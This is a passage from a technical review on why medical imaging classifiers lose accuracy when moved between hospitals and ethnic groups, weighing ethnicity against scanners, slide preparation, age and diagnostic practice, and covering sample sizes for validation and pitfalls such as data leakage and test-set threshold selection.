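The AUC is the share of patient-control pairs in which the patient scores higher, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order and therefore leaves the AUC unchanged. The prevalence formula is such a function, and so is recalibration with a positive slope. A new threshold leaves the scores themselves unchanged and only selects a different pair of sensitivity and specificity from those the classifier could already reach.

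*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) shows that recalibration can make a model's probabilities right on average without improving how well it ranks patients. The model predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy from the radiation dose, not from images. It badly underestimated the risk in local patients. Recalibration brought the intercept and slope to their ideal values, but the AUC stayed at 0.666, so the model still separated patients poorly.

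The same limit applies to the ADNI-trained network that Bae and colleagues tested on Koreans, since they had already picked the best threshold for the Korean scans. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* (2026) found both problems in a model of chronic lung disease that doesn't read images. At its fixed threshold, the model caught only 36.9% of cases in a Chinese clinic. It predicted far too few cases, which a new intercept would fix, but its AUC was 0.693, so a lower threshold would catch more cases but also raise many false alarms.

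The limit applies when the developer uses one function for all patients. Correcting groups of patients differently can change the order of patients from different groups and improve overall accuracy, which is how Blum and colleagues' separate thresholds outperformed the best shared one. Sung and colleagues found a smaller gain from setting thresholds by age and sex, with estimated sensitivity rising from 75.0% to 76.9% at a specificity of 96.1%. The ranking within each machine or age group does not change.

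On the Philips machines in the Swiss study, the classifier may have had a ranking problem as well as a threshold problem. Even at its own threshold, it caught 77.1% of the cancers on those machines, while radiologists had caught 94.3%. The manufacturer had trained it mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images. The estimate is rough because it is based on 35 cancers, but Blum and colleagues think hospitals may have to stop using such software on some machines. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to compensate for moderate drift, but think a substantial change in how the images are made may require retraining the network.

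## Whether ethnicity or something else causes the loss of accuracy

The remedy depends on what caused the loss of accuracy. If a new scanner has shifted every patient's score, a hospital may be able to realign the scores without using any diagnosed cases. If the disease looks different in local patients, the network needs diagnosed local cases to learn from.

Some researchers think bodies and diseases differ enough between ethnic groups to make a classifier trained on one group less accurate on another. Lee and colleagues gave this explanation when their ADNI-trained network performed poorly on Korean patients. Others attribute the loss to scanners, protocols, disease severity and diagnostic practice, which differ along with ethnicity.

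If ethnicity causes the loss of accuracy, a classifier trained on white Americans should do worse on Korean Americans scanned on the same machines, but keep its accuracy at a distant hospital whose patients are also white. If the other changes cause the loss, the classifier should do well on the Korean Americans and lose accuracy at the distant hospital.

### American and Chinese tumour slides

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Development and interpretation of a pathomics-based model*, report one of the largest drops in accuracy. Their classifier examines slides of colorectal cancers for microsatellite instability, a build-up of mutations in tumours that cannot repair errors in their DNA. About 15% of colorectal cancers have it, and it makes them more likely to respond to certain immunotherapies. Many patients are never tested because the standard tests are slow and costly, but pathologists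 make slides for almost every cancer patient.

Pathologists outlined the tumour on each slide, and software cut that area into small square patches, a few hundred per slide on average. A network scored each patch for instability. Two simpler classifiers then summarised the patch scores for the whole slide, and the researchers combined the two outputs.

Cao and colleagues trained the system on 70% of 429 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of mainly Western patients. The AUC was 0.885 on the other 30%, but 0.650 (95% confidence interval 0.606 to 0.693) on 785 patients from three Chinese medical centres. Fine-tuning on 10% of the Chinese patients, about 78 people, raised it to 0.850 on the rest, and fine-tuning on 70% raised it to 0.926. Cao and colleagues name both race and slide preparation as differences between the cohorts, but the cohorts also differed in other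 ways.

| | American cohort | Chinese cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour site | Colon | Colon and rectum |
| Slide preparation | Frozen | Fixed in formalin, embedded in paraffin |
| Test for instability | Score computed from DNA sequencing | Changes in at least two of five DNA markers |
| Unstable tumours | 71 of 429 (17%) | 164 of 785 (21%) |

Arithmetic can dispose of some of these. The difference in prevalence cannot have lowered the AUC. The difference between the two tests for instability could have lowered it, but probably not by much. Suppose the tests disagree about some tumours, and the disagreements have nothing to do with how the tumours look. Then

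measured AUC = 0.5 + (original AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b),

where a is the share of tumours unstable on the Chinese test that the American test would call stable, and b is the share of tumours stable on the Chinese test that the American test would call unstable. To turn 0.885 into 0.650, a and b would have to add up to 0.61. Cao and colleagues note that the existing tests differ in sensitivity and specificity, but two accepted tests are very unlikely to disagree on that scale.

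Slide preparation is a much more likely cause. Freezing tissue crystallises the water in it, which distorts the tissue's structure, while paraffin sections keep the structure clearer. Cao and colleagues tried to remove the difference by standardising the colours of the slides, but this did not work well enough. A network that had learned to recognise instability in frozen tissue might fail on paraffin sections from patients of any ethnicity. Arranging the results by patient group and preparation shows the gap in the study's design.

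| | Frozen slides | Paraffin slides |
|---|---|---|
| American patients | 0.885 | Not tested |
| Chinese patients | Not tested | 0.650 |

The study measures only the combined effect of the patients and the slide preparation, a loss of 0.235 in AUC, so it can't show how much each contributed. Testing either missing combination of patients and preparation would separate the two effects. An AUC near 0.65 on paraffin slides from American patients would indicate that preparation caused the loss, and an AUC near 0.88 would indicate that the patients or the Chinese laboratories did.

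As with the Korean brain scans of Lee and colleagues, the recovery after fine-tuning doesn't show what caused the loss. Fine-tuning on American paraffin slides and then testing on the Chinese ones would be more informative, because the network could adapt to paraffin but not to Chinese patients. The 0.926 is even weaker evidence about ethnicity. By then the network had trained on about 550 Chinese patients, compared with 300 American ones, and Cao and colleagues give no result for a network trained on the Chinese patients alone.

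Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier classifier by Kather and colleagues, which was trained on the same American atlas and scored below 0.70 on a Japanese cohort. Both poor results in East Asia involved a change of hospital and laboratory as well as population, so ethnicity may not be the cause.

### Age in the Singapore study

Confounding can also make a transfer look better than it was. When Wee and colleagues fine-tuned their cortical-thickness network on Singapore participants, it reached 71.1% accuracy at separating healthy people from those with MCI. The table gives the average ages and test scores of the two cohorts, which suggest how much of that accuracy may have come from something other than recognising disease. Mini-Mental State Examination scores fall as people get worse, while scores on the Clinical Dementia Rating, a clinician's judgement summed over several areas of daily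 life, rise.

| Group | Age | Mini-Mental score | Dementia rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-2, healthy | 75.6 | 29.0 | 0.1 |
| ADNI-2, late MCI | 73.7 | 27.3 | 1.8 |
| ADNI-2, Alzheimer's | 75.3 | 21.8 | 5.7 |
| Singapore, healthy | 67.4 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Singapore, moderate MCI | 74.1 | 21.0 | 0.9 |
| Singapore, Alzheimer's | 76.5 | 15.3 | 6.7 |

The healthy people in ADNI-2 were about as old as the patients, but those in Singapore were almost seven years younger than the people with MCI and nine years younger than those with Alzheimer's. The cortex thins with age as well as with disease, so a network that detected only age-related thinning would have classified many of the Singapore participants correctly.

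As a rough calculation, if ages in each group follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Wee and colleagues report, a rule that classifies everyone over 70.5 as impaired would correctly identify about 71% of the people with MCI and about 73% of the healthy people. The fine-tuned network correctly identified 73.7% and 69.2%, so it did no better overall than the age rule. The network may still have detected real disease, since its input was thickness, not age, but its accuracy in Singapore is not evidence that it did.

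The same rule would mark about 78% of the 43 Alzheimer's patients as impaired, and the network marked 88.4%. The roughly ten extra points may reflect disease. These patients' disease was also more advanced than that of the ADNI-2 patients by both measures in the table.

Severity is harder to compare for MCI. The Singapore group scored far lower than ADNI-2's late-MCI group on the Mini-Mental test, and even slightly lower than ADNI-2's Alzheimer's patients, but clinicians rated their dementia as milder. Schooling and language probably explain part of the gap in scores, since healthy people in Singapore also scored 2.5 points lower than those in ADNI-2. Wee and colleagues note that the Singapore study used a lower cut-off, which other researchers had validated in Asian patients. Matching the two cohorts on the Mini-Mental score alone would therefore pair Singaporeans with Americans at a later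 stage of disease.

Bae and colleagues avoided most of this by matching their Korean and ADNI participants on age, sex and dementia rating. The two Alzheimer's groups had almost equal summed ratings, 4.5 in ADNI and 4.3 in Korea. Their comparison is therefore fairer than most, but it still can't separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of scanners, schooling and diagnostic tests.

### Brain shape

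Ethnic groups differ, but a difference can explain a loss of accuracy only if it affects the images the network receives and changes the relationship between a scan's appearance and the disease.

Bae and colleagues cite, as evidence that Asian brains are wider and shorter, a 2016 study by H. Lee and co-workers, who built a template, or average brain, from healthy older Koreans. Bae and colleagues also cite Tang and co-workers, who built a Chinese brain atlas in 2010 and compared Chinese with Caucasian brains. Researchers build such templates because software that aligns scans works less well when the template and the patient have differently shaped heads.

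How developers prepare the scans determines whether brain shape can mislead a classifier. Bae and colleagues only moved and rotated each brain, including those in the ADNI scans, to fit the Korean template, so the network received each brain's original proportions. Wee and colleagues warped every cortex onto a common atlas and gave the network only the thickness at each point, so the outline of a wider brain could not have misled it. If shape were the main cause of lost accuracy, networks given warped brains should transfer better than networks given original ones. A developer can test that by preparing the same scans both ways.

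Bae and colleagues think their networks transferred because Alzheimer's shrinks the hippocampus and its surroundings in much the same way across populations, and they cite studies of white, Chinese and African American patients. If head shape differed between populations but the pattern of shrinkage did not, that would be only a covariate shift.

### The claim that diagnoses fail in Japanese Americans

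Bae and colleagues also cite evidence that the clinical diagnosis agrees with the autopsy for 90% of Caucasians but 34% of Japanese Americans. If doctors misdiagnosed two in three Asian patients, a network could score badly on these patients because the labels used to test it were wrong.

The two percentages come from unconnected studies. The 90% is from a 1994 paper by Galasko and co-workers that compares clinical diagnoses of dementia with autopsy findings. The 34% is credited to *Recent clinical-pathologic research on the causes of dementia in late life* (2005), which covers 363 Japanese American men from the Honolulu-Asia Aging Study. Its abstract gives no rate of agreement, but it reports that 56% had a diagnosis of probable or possible Alzheimer's during life and that 19% had the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's as the only or dominant damage at autopsy. The 34% probably comes from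 dividing 19 by 56.

That ratio is a poor measure of agreement. It equals the share of correct diagnoses only if every man whose brain showed mainly Alzheimer's damage had also received the diagnosis, and otherwise the true share is lower. The ratio also counts an Alzheimer's diagnosis as wrong if the man had mixed disease. Almost 40% of the men had significant mixtures of damage, and a doctor who diagnosed Alzheimer's in a man with both plaques and damaged blood vessels was at least partly right. Accepting mixed cases as correct would give a higher figure.

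The comparison also has the same problem as the imaging studies, since the two groups differ in more than ethnicity. The Honolulu participants were all very old men. They belonged to a community study of dementia, where vascular damage is often more common than among patients of specialist clinics. According to *The Honolulu-Asia Aging Study* (2012), their rates of dementia and its main types at each age were generally similar to those in other populations.

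Bae and colleagues' Korean results are also hard to reconcile with a diagnostic accuracy of 34%. If only 34% of the Korean patients had Alzheimer's and the rest had brains like those of healthy people, even a perfect detector would reach an AUC of only 0.34 + 0.66/2 = 0.67, because it could not tell the misdiagnosed patients from healthy people. The Korean-trained network reached 0.91 on Korean patients, so either the diagnoses were much more accurate than 34%, or the other dementias also shrink the brain enough for the network to score them highly.

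Diagnostic accuracy could still vary between groups for other reasons. Soria, Huisa and colleagues (2018) point out that researchers developed and validated the procedures for diagnosing dementia largely in well-educated, English-speaking, non-Latino people. They compared diagnoses with autopsies in Latino patients at a single research centre, the University of California, San Diego. This is a better way to look for such a difference than comparing two unrelated cohorts.

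American autopsy records contain racial differences in the disease itself. *Neuropathologic differences by race from the National Alzheimer's* (2016) reports that Alzheimer's damage, Lewy bodies (protein clumps that cause another dementia) and vascular damage were more common in African Americans than in Caucasians, while two rarer kinds of damage were less common. Variants of the APOE gene accounted for most of the difference in Alzheimer's damage. A category such as race may therefore stand in for something a hospital could measure in each patient, and adjusting for that measurement is more precise than adjusting for the category.

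### Networks that recognise race

The strongest evidence that images differ between groups comes from *Reading Race*, by Gichoya and co-workers. They trained ordinary networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the image alone, which radiologists cannot do. For identifying Black patients on chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.96 to 0.98 at other American hospitals. It was 0.91 for X-rays of the hand, 0.92 for the neck, and about 0.84 for mammograms.

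The researchers then tested possible explanations for how the networks could predict race. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, compared with 0.61 from breast density and age, and at most 0.61 from patients' diagnoses. The networks were therefore not just recognising diseases that are more common in one group. Black Americans have denser bones on average, but removing bone density features from chest X-rays left the AUC at 0.94 or above. The signal was not confined to one part of the image or one level of detail.

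Even when a network was trained only to detect disease, its features contained some information about race. The researchers froze such a network and trained a new last layer on its features to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86.

These findings show that p(x), the distribution of images, differs between racial groups, even within one country, but not that this difference reduces accuracy. For that to happen, a disease classifier would also have to use the difference, and using it would have to lead to wrong answers. For comparison, networks can recognise a person's sex from a brain scan, yet Alzheimer's classifiers work well in both men and women.

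Gichoya and co-workers treat race as a social category, so their networks must detect physical traces correlated with it. These could come from inherited anatomy, living conditions that affect health, or conceivably differences in how clinics take the images. A quirk of one clinic is an unlikely explanation because the tests covered several hospitals, but all of them were American. For a transfer from Boston to Seoul, the study suggests that a network could tell the two groups of patients apart, which was already likely because of differences between scanners.

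### Losses when ethnicity hardly changes

If ethnicity were the main cause, transfers between ethnically similar populations should lose little accuracy. Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, trained two classifiers on ADNI and tested them on patients from eight Dutch university hospitals, who were probably also mostly white. One was a convolutional network and the other a support vector machine, a simpler method that here draws a single flat boundary between patients and controls. Both used maps of grey matter. The table compares their losses with those of the transfers to East Asia.

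| Classifier | Transfer | AUC at home | AUC after transfer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bron and colleagues, support vector machine | ADNI to the Netherlands | 0.940 | 0.896 | 0.044 |
| Bron and colleagues, network | ADNI to the Netherlands | 0.933 | 0.876 | 0.057 |
| Bae and colleagues | ADNI to Korea | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Lu, Chen and colleagues | ADNI to Beijing | 0.963 | 0.913 | 0.050 |
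| Cao and colleagues | American to Chinese tumour slides | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.235 |

The brain scan classifiers lost about as much accuracy when tested in the Netherlands as in Korea or China. These figures show no extra loss due to ethnicity, although a test on a few hundred people could easily miss such a loss if it were 0.02.

Bron and colleagues list possible causes of the loss of accuracy on the Dutch data. The Dutch hospitals used more varied MRI protocols. ADNI admitted patients by strict cut-offs on cognitive scores, and the Dutch study did not. The Dutch controls had all come to a memory clinic with complaints, whereas most ADNI controls had none. The Dutch controls were also ten years younger than the Dutch patients, which should have made the task easier, so the loss might have been larger had the two groups been the same age. The losses ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for predicting which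 people with MCI would develop dementia. The two studies defined MCI differently, and the Dutch group was small.

The earlier tests that Bron and colleagues review support the same conclusion. Accuracy losses at outside institutions ranged from small to severe, and the severe losses occurred where the new cohort's rules for admitting and diagnosing patients differed most from the training cohort's.

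Losses of this size are common in radiology. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 deep learning algorithms on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). None of the study characteristics they examined was associated with the size of the fall.

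If an imported classifier loses 0.05 at a hospital in Seoul, the loss needs no special explanation, because about half of all algorithms lose that much on outside data. An ethnic difference could still be part of it. A loss of 0.235, as on the Chinese tumour slides, is far outside the usual range and suggests a large change, such as the one from frozen to paraffin sections. The review is only a rough guide, however. According to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, its studies covered many diseases, kinds of scan and measures of performance, and the outside datasets were usually smaller. Researchers may also be less likely to publish bad results, in which case typical losses are larger than these figures suggest.

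### Designs that separate the causes

The simplest way to isolate the effect of ethnicity is to study several ethnic groups at the same hospital, with the same scanners and the same doctors making the diagnoses. Developers would train the classifier on one group and test it on all of them. The groups can still differ in age, disease severity and education, so developers also have to match patients on these factors or adjust for them.

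Wang and colleagues came close to this design by comparing Black and white participants in the same, mostly American, studies. Ethnicity caused almost no loss of accuracy there, which fits the small distances they measured between racial groups. But their models didn't take whole images as input, and a network that does might lose more accuracy.

Lal Khakpoor and colleagues found that models lost accuracy when moved from white to African American children. Scanning in a different country cannot explain this loss, but schooling and family income might. Both affect cognitive test scores and differ between the groups, so the relation between brain and test score can change even if anatomy doesn't.

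Filshtein and co-workers used a more careful version of this design in an autopsy study of people with dementia whom the Alzheimer's centre at the University of California, Davis, had evaluated during life. The study included 35 Black, 28 Hispanic and 360 non-Hispanic white people. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how common each kind of brain damage would be among white people if that group had the characteristics of each minority group, rather than comparing the raw rates. An imaging team could do the same with a classifier's errors by modelling how the error rate among white patients depends on age, sex and severity, predicting the rate for white patients with the same mix of these characteristics as the local Korean patients, and comparing that prediction with the error rate among the Korean patients.

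Matching on one characteristic at a time is cruder but can still be informative. When Lu, Chen and colleagues matched their Beijing participants to ADNI's on age, almost all of the loss in AUC disappeared, though the matched group was small. Ethnicity and scanner were the same before and after matching, so neither can explain the improvement.

The reverse design keeps the patients alike and varies the machines. The Swiss mammography study by Blum and colleagues comes close to this. It found much lower sensitivity on Philips machines than on the others, but each machine scanned different women, so their cancers may have differed too. Scanning the same volunteers on every machine removes that doubt, because any change in a person's score must then come from the scan. This is expensive, and researchers usually do it with a few healthy people, which shows how much the scores change but not how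 many patients the classifier would miss.

No study of Alzheimer's MRI described here scanned two ethnic groups, matched for age and severity, on each of two kinds of machine. Bae and colleagues have some of the data for such a comparison, because 82 of their ADNI participants were scanned on Philips machines, as all the Korean participants were. They could test the Korean-trained network separately on those 82 and on the other 308. If it did much better on the Philips scans, the manufacturer would explain part of the loss. With only 82 people, about half of them patients, the AUC would be uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, so the test could detect only a large effect of the scanner.

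## How many local cases are enough, and what small tests can show

A hospital needs its diagnosed scans both to adapt a model and to test it. Patients used for adaptation, even just to set a threshold, are no longer available for testing.

Most of the encouraging results from small samples, such as those Wang and colleagues got by adding 10% of each target group, are about adapting a model. Testing whether the adapted model works often takes far more patients.

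### How precise a small test is

Wee and colleagues' fine-tuned network marked 38 of 43 Alzheimer's patients in Singapore as impaired, a sensitivity of 88%. Another 43 patients from the same clinics would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 95% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so the network might miss as many as one patient in four or as few as one in twenty.

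For larger samples a simpler formula is accurate enough. If a classifier's sensitivity is p and n patients have the disease, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, turn this round to find how many patients a test needs:

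n = p(1−p) / (margin/1.96)².

Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 138 patients with the disease (0.09/0.0255²). A hospital would need about 460 scans to find that many if 30% of its scans show the disease, and about 1,380 if 10% do. Halving the margin of error quadruples these numbers. Estimating a similar specificity to the same precision takes another 138 healthy people, though they are usually easier to find.

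Whittle and colleagues warn that the simple formula is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. For the 43 Singapore patients it gives 79% to 98%, and both limits are too high. The table shows how slowly Wilson's interval narrows as patients are added, for a classifier that catches nine patients in ten.

| Patients with the disease | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
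| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 40 | 36 | 77% to 96% |
| 60 | 54 | 80% to 95% |
| 140 | 126 | 84% to 94% |

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large medical imaging conference, and found that more than half gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. Companies, however, must include confidence intervals when they submit an AI device to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026).

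### Published guidance on the size of a test

A common rule of thumb is to test a classifier on at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. It draws on resampling studies such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), in which Collins, Ogundimu and Altman used a large dataset to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome that the model predicts, and ideally 200 or more.

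Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept the rule as a starting point but object that it ignores the particular model and clinic. For example, the precision of a test also depends on how widely the model's scores are spread. They replace the rule with four sample-size calculations and use the largest result.

One calculation concerns the ratio of observed to expected cases, where the expected number is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. If φ is the share of patients with the disease, the required sample is

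N = (1−φ) / (φ·SE²),

where SE is the standard error that the researchers will accept for the logarithm of the ratio. The other calculations concern the calibration slope, the AUC, and net benefit, which weighs the cases a model catches at a given threshold against its false alarms. Researchers have to supply the expected prevalence, AUC and spread of scores in advance, and Riley and colleagues suggest taking them from the study that developed the model.

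Their worked example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% did. Testing it requires 347 patients for the AUC, 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 949 for the calibration slope, so the test needs 949 in total, 408 of whom would deteriorate. The rule of thumb would have given about 233 patients. The covid-19 model doesn't read images, but the same method applies to models that do. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* points out that testing a model involves no fitting, so the model's complexity is irrelevant.

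Calibration takes the most patients to test because it requires enough of them at every level of risk. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 0.6 to 1. Among those with a predicted risk below 0.05, it ranged from 0 to about 0.3. A hospital that tested the model on 100 patients could easily conclude that it needed recalibrating, and recalibrating would make it worse.

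A hospital with a fixed number of scans can rearrange the same formulas to estimate how wide its confidence intervals will be before it spends anything on the test. The guidance doesn't cover how many patients are needed to update a model.

### How many cases adaptation needs

No comparable formula gives the number of cases needed for fine-tuning. Researchers instead fine-tune a model on increasing numbers of cases and plot its performance, and the curves differ widely between studies. The Spanish fetal ultrasound network stopped improving after a handful of women per African country, while Cao and colleagues' tumour classifier was still improving somewhere between 78 and 550 Chinese patients.

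The adjustments that need the least local data use no diagnoses. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes a classifier for slides of stomach tissue that adjusts to a new hospital by estimating the average of that hospital's features. Ten unlabelled slides gave an AUC within 0.001 of the AUC from all of the hospital's slides. Ten were enough partly because the adjustment had little effect on the AUC. Using the average of the four training hospitals instead, with no local slides, lowered it only from 0.837 to 0.836.

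Retraining weights on ten images can make a model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) tested a network that outlines the fetal head on ultrasound. The network was trained on Dutch hospital images and moved to a $1,350 handheld probe at an American clinic, so the main change was the device, not the patients' ethnicity. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies on between 2 and 27 local images and measured the error on 18 patients, always leaving the test patient out of the training images. They repeated this five times for each number of training images, choosing the images at random. The table gives the average error against a manual tracing of the same image, and how far apart the five measurements of one head were on average. The heads measured about 312 mm around.

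| Training images | Average error | Range across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 mm | – |
| 2 | 11.8 mm | 19.6 mm |
| 4 | 10.6 mm | 12.9 mm |
| 8 | 9.5 mm | 11.4 mm |
| 16 | 9.5 mm | 8.6 mm |
| 27 | 8.7 mm | 5.7 mm |

Adapting the network with two images made it significantly worse. With four or more, the error tended to fall, but Gao and colleagues found no significant improvement over the unchanged network at any number of images when they compared the network's measurements with the hospital's own. The largest gain on that comparison was 1.4 mm, and a test on 18 patients could detect only gains of about 3 mm or more, so the study can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

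In ten patients, a sonographer also measured the head on the same handheld image the network used, and the network's measurement was always smaller. Adding a constant, estimated for each patient from the other nine, cut the average disagreement from 8.1 mm to 3.5 mm. This correction did not bring the network closer to the hospital's measurements, which came from a different machine.

In *Brain age pre-training for prediction of Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues measured how the performance of Alzheimer's classifiers on brain MRI changed with the amount of training data. They started with a network trained on 53,542 scans to estimate a person's age. They either trained a small classifier on its frozen features or fine-tuned all its layers, and compared both methods with training the same network design from scratch. The data came from 1,272 people in ADNI, the Australian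 AIBL study and a Singapore cohort. They used 50 to 997 people for training and validation, with 50 random splits at each size.

With 400 people or more, training from scratch was significantly better than using frozen features. Full fine-tuning and training from scratch never differed significantly, even with 50 people, where fine-tuning would be expected to help most. Results at that size are noisy, so a real advantage could have gone undetected. The source network had learned to estimate age rather than recognise dementia, and most participants came from ADNI, so this was not a transfer between populations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend frozen features below 400 people because they need less computing, not because they were more accurate.

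### Whose scans to train on

A hospital also has to decide whether to adapt a model on one group of patients or on a mixture. *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* (Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. The study grouped patients by age, under 60 or 60 and over, so its results apply to ethnicity only by analogy.

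For the chest X-rays, the researchers fine-tuned EVA-X, a foundation model for such images, to recognise an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They trained it on younger patients only, older patients only, or both. Each training set had between 100 and 500 X-rays showing the disease and 5,000 without it. They scored the models by average precision, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the patients marked positive have the disease. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the prevalence, which was 0.9% in younger patients and 6.2% in older ones.

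With 100 positive X-rays, training on a mix of ages reached an average precision of 0.538, while training only on younger patients scored 0.058 higher and training only on older patients scored 0.105 higher. With 300, mixed training beat younger-only training by 0.030. With 500, neither single-age-group model had a significant advantage.

Both single-age-group models beat the mixed model on a test set that included both age groups, so a match between training and test patients can't explain the result. The result therefore doesn't show that a hospital with few cases should train only on the group it will serve. The mixed model may have used age as a shortcut if most of the positive X-rays in its training set came from older people, whereas a model trained on one age group would have had less opportunity to do so. Chance could also explain the result. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues calculated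 their intervals by resampling the test patients 20,000 times, which accounts for luck in who was tested, but they did not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary from run to run.

The advantage did not appear on the retinal photographs either. The researchers fine-tuned another foundation model, RETFound-Green, to detect diabetic damage in them and found no significant difference between single-group and mixed training with 100 or 400 positive images. With 300, mixed training beat older-only training by 0.054.

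Few hospitals with limited data could copy this experiment. Besides the 5,000 negative X-rays, the researchers had roughly 13,000 in a validation set for choosing the best epoch. A hospital with 60 positive scans has fewer than the smallest number they tested, and their results were least stable at the smallest sizes.

### How small studies overstate accuracy

If a developer uses the test patients to choose the best training epoch, the reported score is partly luck. Suppose ten versions of a network all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each on 40 patients. Each result has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, and if the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average. Networks from successive epochs make similar mistakes, so the score is inflated by less than this, but using the same patients to choose the learning rate and which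 layers to freeze inflates it further.

A separate validation set removes the bias from tuning on the test patients but requires more patients. Nested cross-validation uses the available patients more efficiently. The developer divides them into five equal parts and sets one aside for testing. The developer then splits the patients in the other four parts again to choose the epoch, learning rate and threshold, and runs the chosen model once on the part set aside. Repeating this for each of the five parts gives every patient a score from a model that was not trained or tuned on their data. The result measures the whole training procedure rather than one finished network, because each part has its own model, possibly with different settings.

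Repeated images of one person cause much larger errors. Many Alzheimer's classifiers read single slices of a brain scan, and shuffling all the slices before splitting them puts slices of the same brain in both the training and test sets. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three networks on the same slices, split either by slice or by person. The table gives the range of test accuracy across the three networks.

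| Data | Split by patient | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 200 people | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| OASIS, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS, 200 people with random diagnoses | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, the researchers assigned the diagnoses at random, so the networks could learn nothing about the disease. They still reached about 95% because they recognised each person's brain from the slices they had trained on and repeated that person's label. The inflation was worst with 34 people, a sample size that a single clinic might have.

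The error has affected many published results. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. Those that clearly split by patient reported accuracies of 66–90%, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95–99%. Other differences between the studies could contribute to that gap, but Yagis and colleagues produced a similar gap by changing only the split. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed used slices or patches. Few of those that used them with convolutional networks said whether they had split by patient.

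Splitting the data by patient keeps images of the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets, and it requires no extra data. The developer must make the split before cutting scans into slices or making altered copies of them, and must keep images of both of a patient's eyes or breasts in the same set.

A single draw of training cases can also mislead. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, two networks fine-tuned on different sets of four images could easily differ by a centimetre on the same head. Even when every run used the same 27 images, the randomness of training alone produced an average range of 5.7 mm. The developer should repeat the draw and the training many times and publish the spread, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their 50 splits.

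That spread is not a confidence interval for new patients. *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* reports an AUC of 0.745 for its transferred network on OASIS, with a 95% interval of 0.730 to 0.763. The researchers calculated the interval across ten repeats of cross-validation on the same 25 Alzheimer's patients and 124 controls, so it shows how little the result depends on the way they shuffled those people. For a sample of that size, the AUC formula that Riley and colleagues use gives an interval of about 0.64 to 0.85, six times as wide. By contrast, the interval from Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues accounts for variation among test patients but not for variation from training. A complete account of the uncertainty includes both kinds of variation.

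Learning curves can mislead when the test set shrinks as the training share grows. Cao and colleagues tested on about 707 patients after fine-tuning on 10% of their Chinese cohort and on about 235 after fine-tuning on 70%, so part of the difference between the two AUCs may come from the change of test patients. The later points are also the least precise, because they are based on the fewest test patients. A developer can avoid both problems by fixing the test set first and varying only the training cases. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), which automates the adaptation of networks that outline organs, does this on a very small scale, testing on the same ten separate scans whether it has 5 labelled scans for adaptation or 20.

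The last error is to choose the threshold on the test cohort, as Bae and colleagues did in Korea and Lu, Chen and colleagues did in Beijing. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect for a questionnaire that, like a classifier, gives each person a score. They pooled data from 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression, and drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes. In each study they picked the threshold with the highest Youden's index and compared its apparent sensitivity with its true sensitivity. The apparent sensitivity was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points in studies of 100 people, 4.9 in studies of 200 and 2.2 in studies of 500. The error in specificity stayed within one point, probably because there were nine times as many people without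 depression, which left less noise for the threshold to fit.

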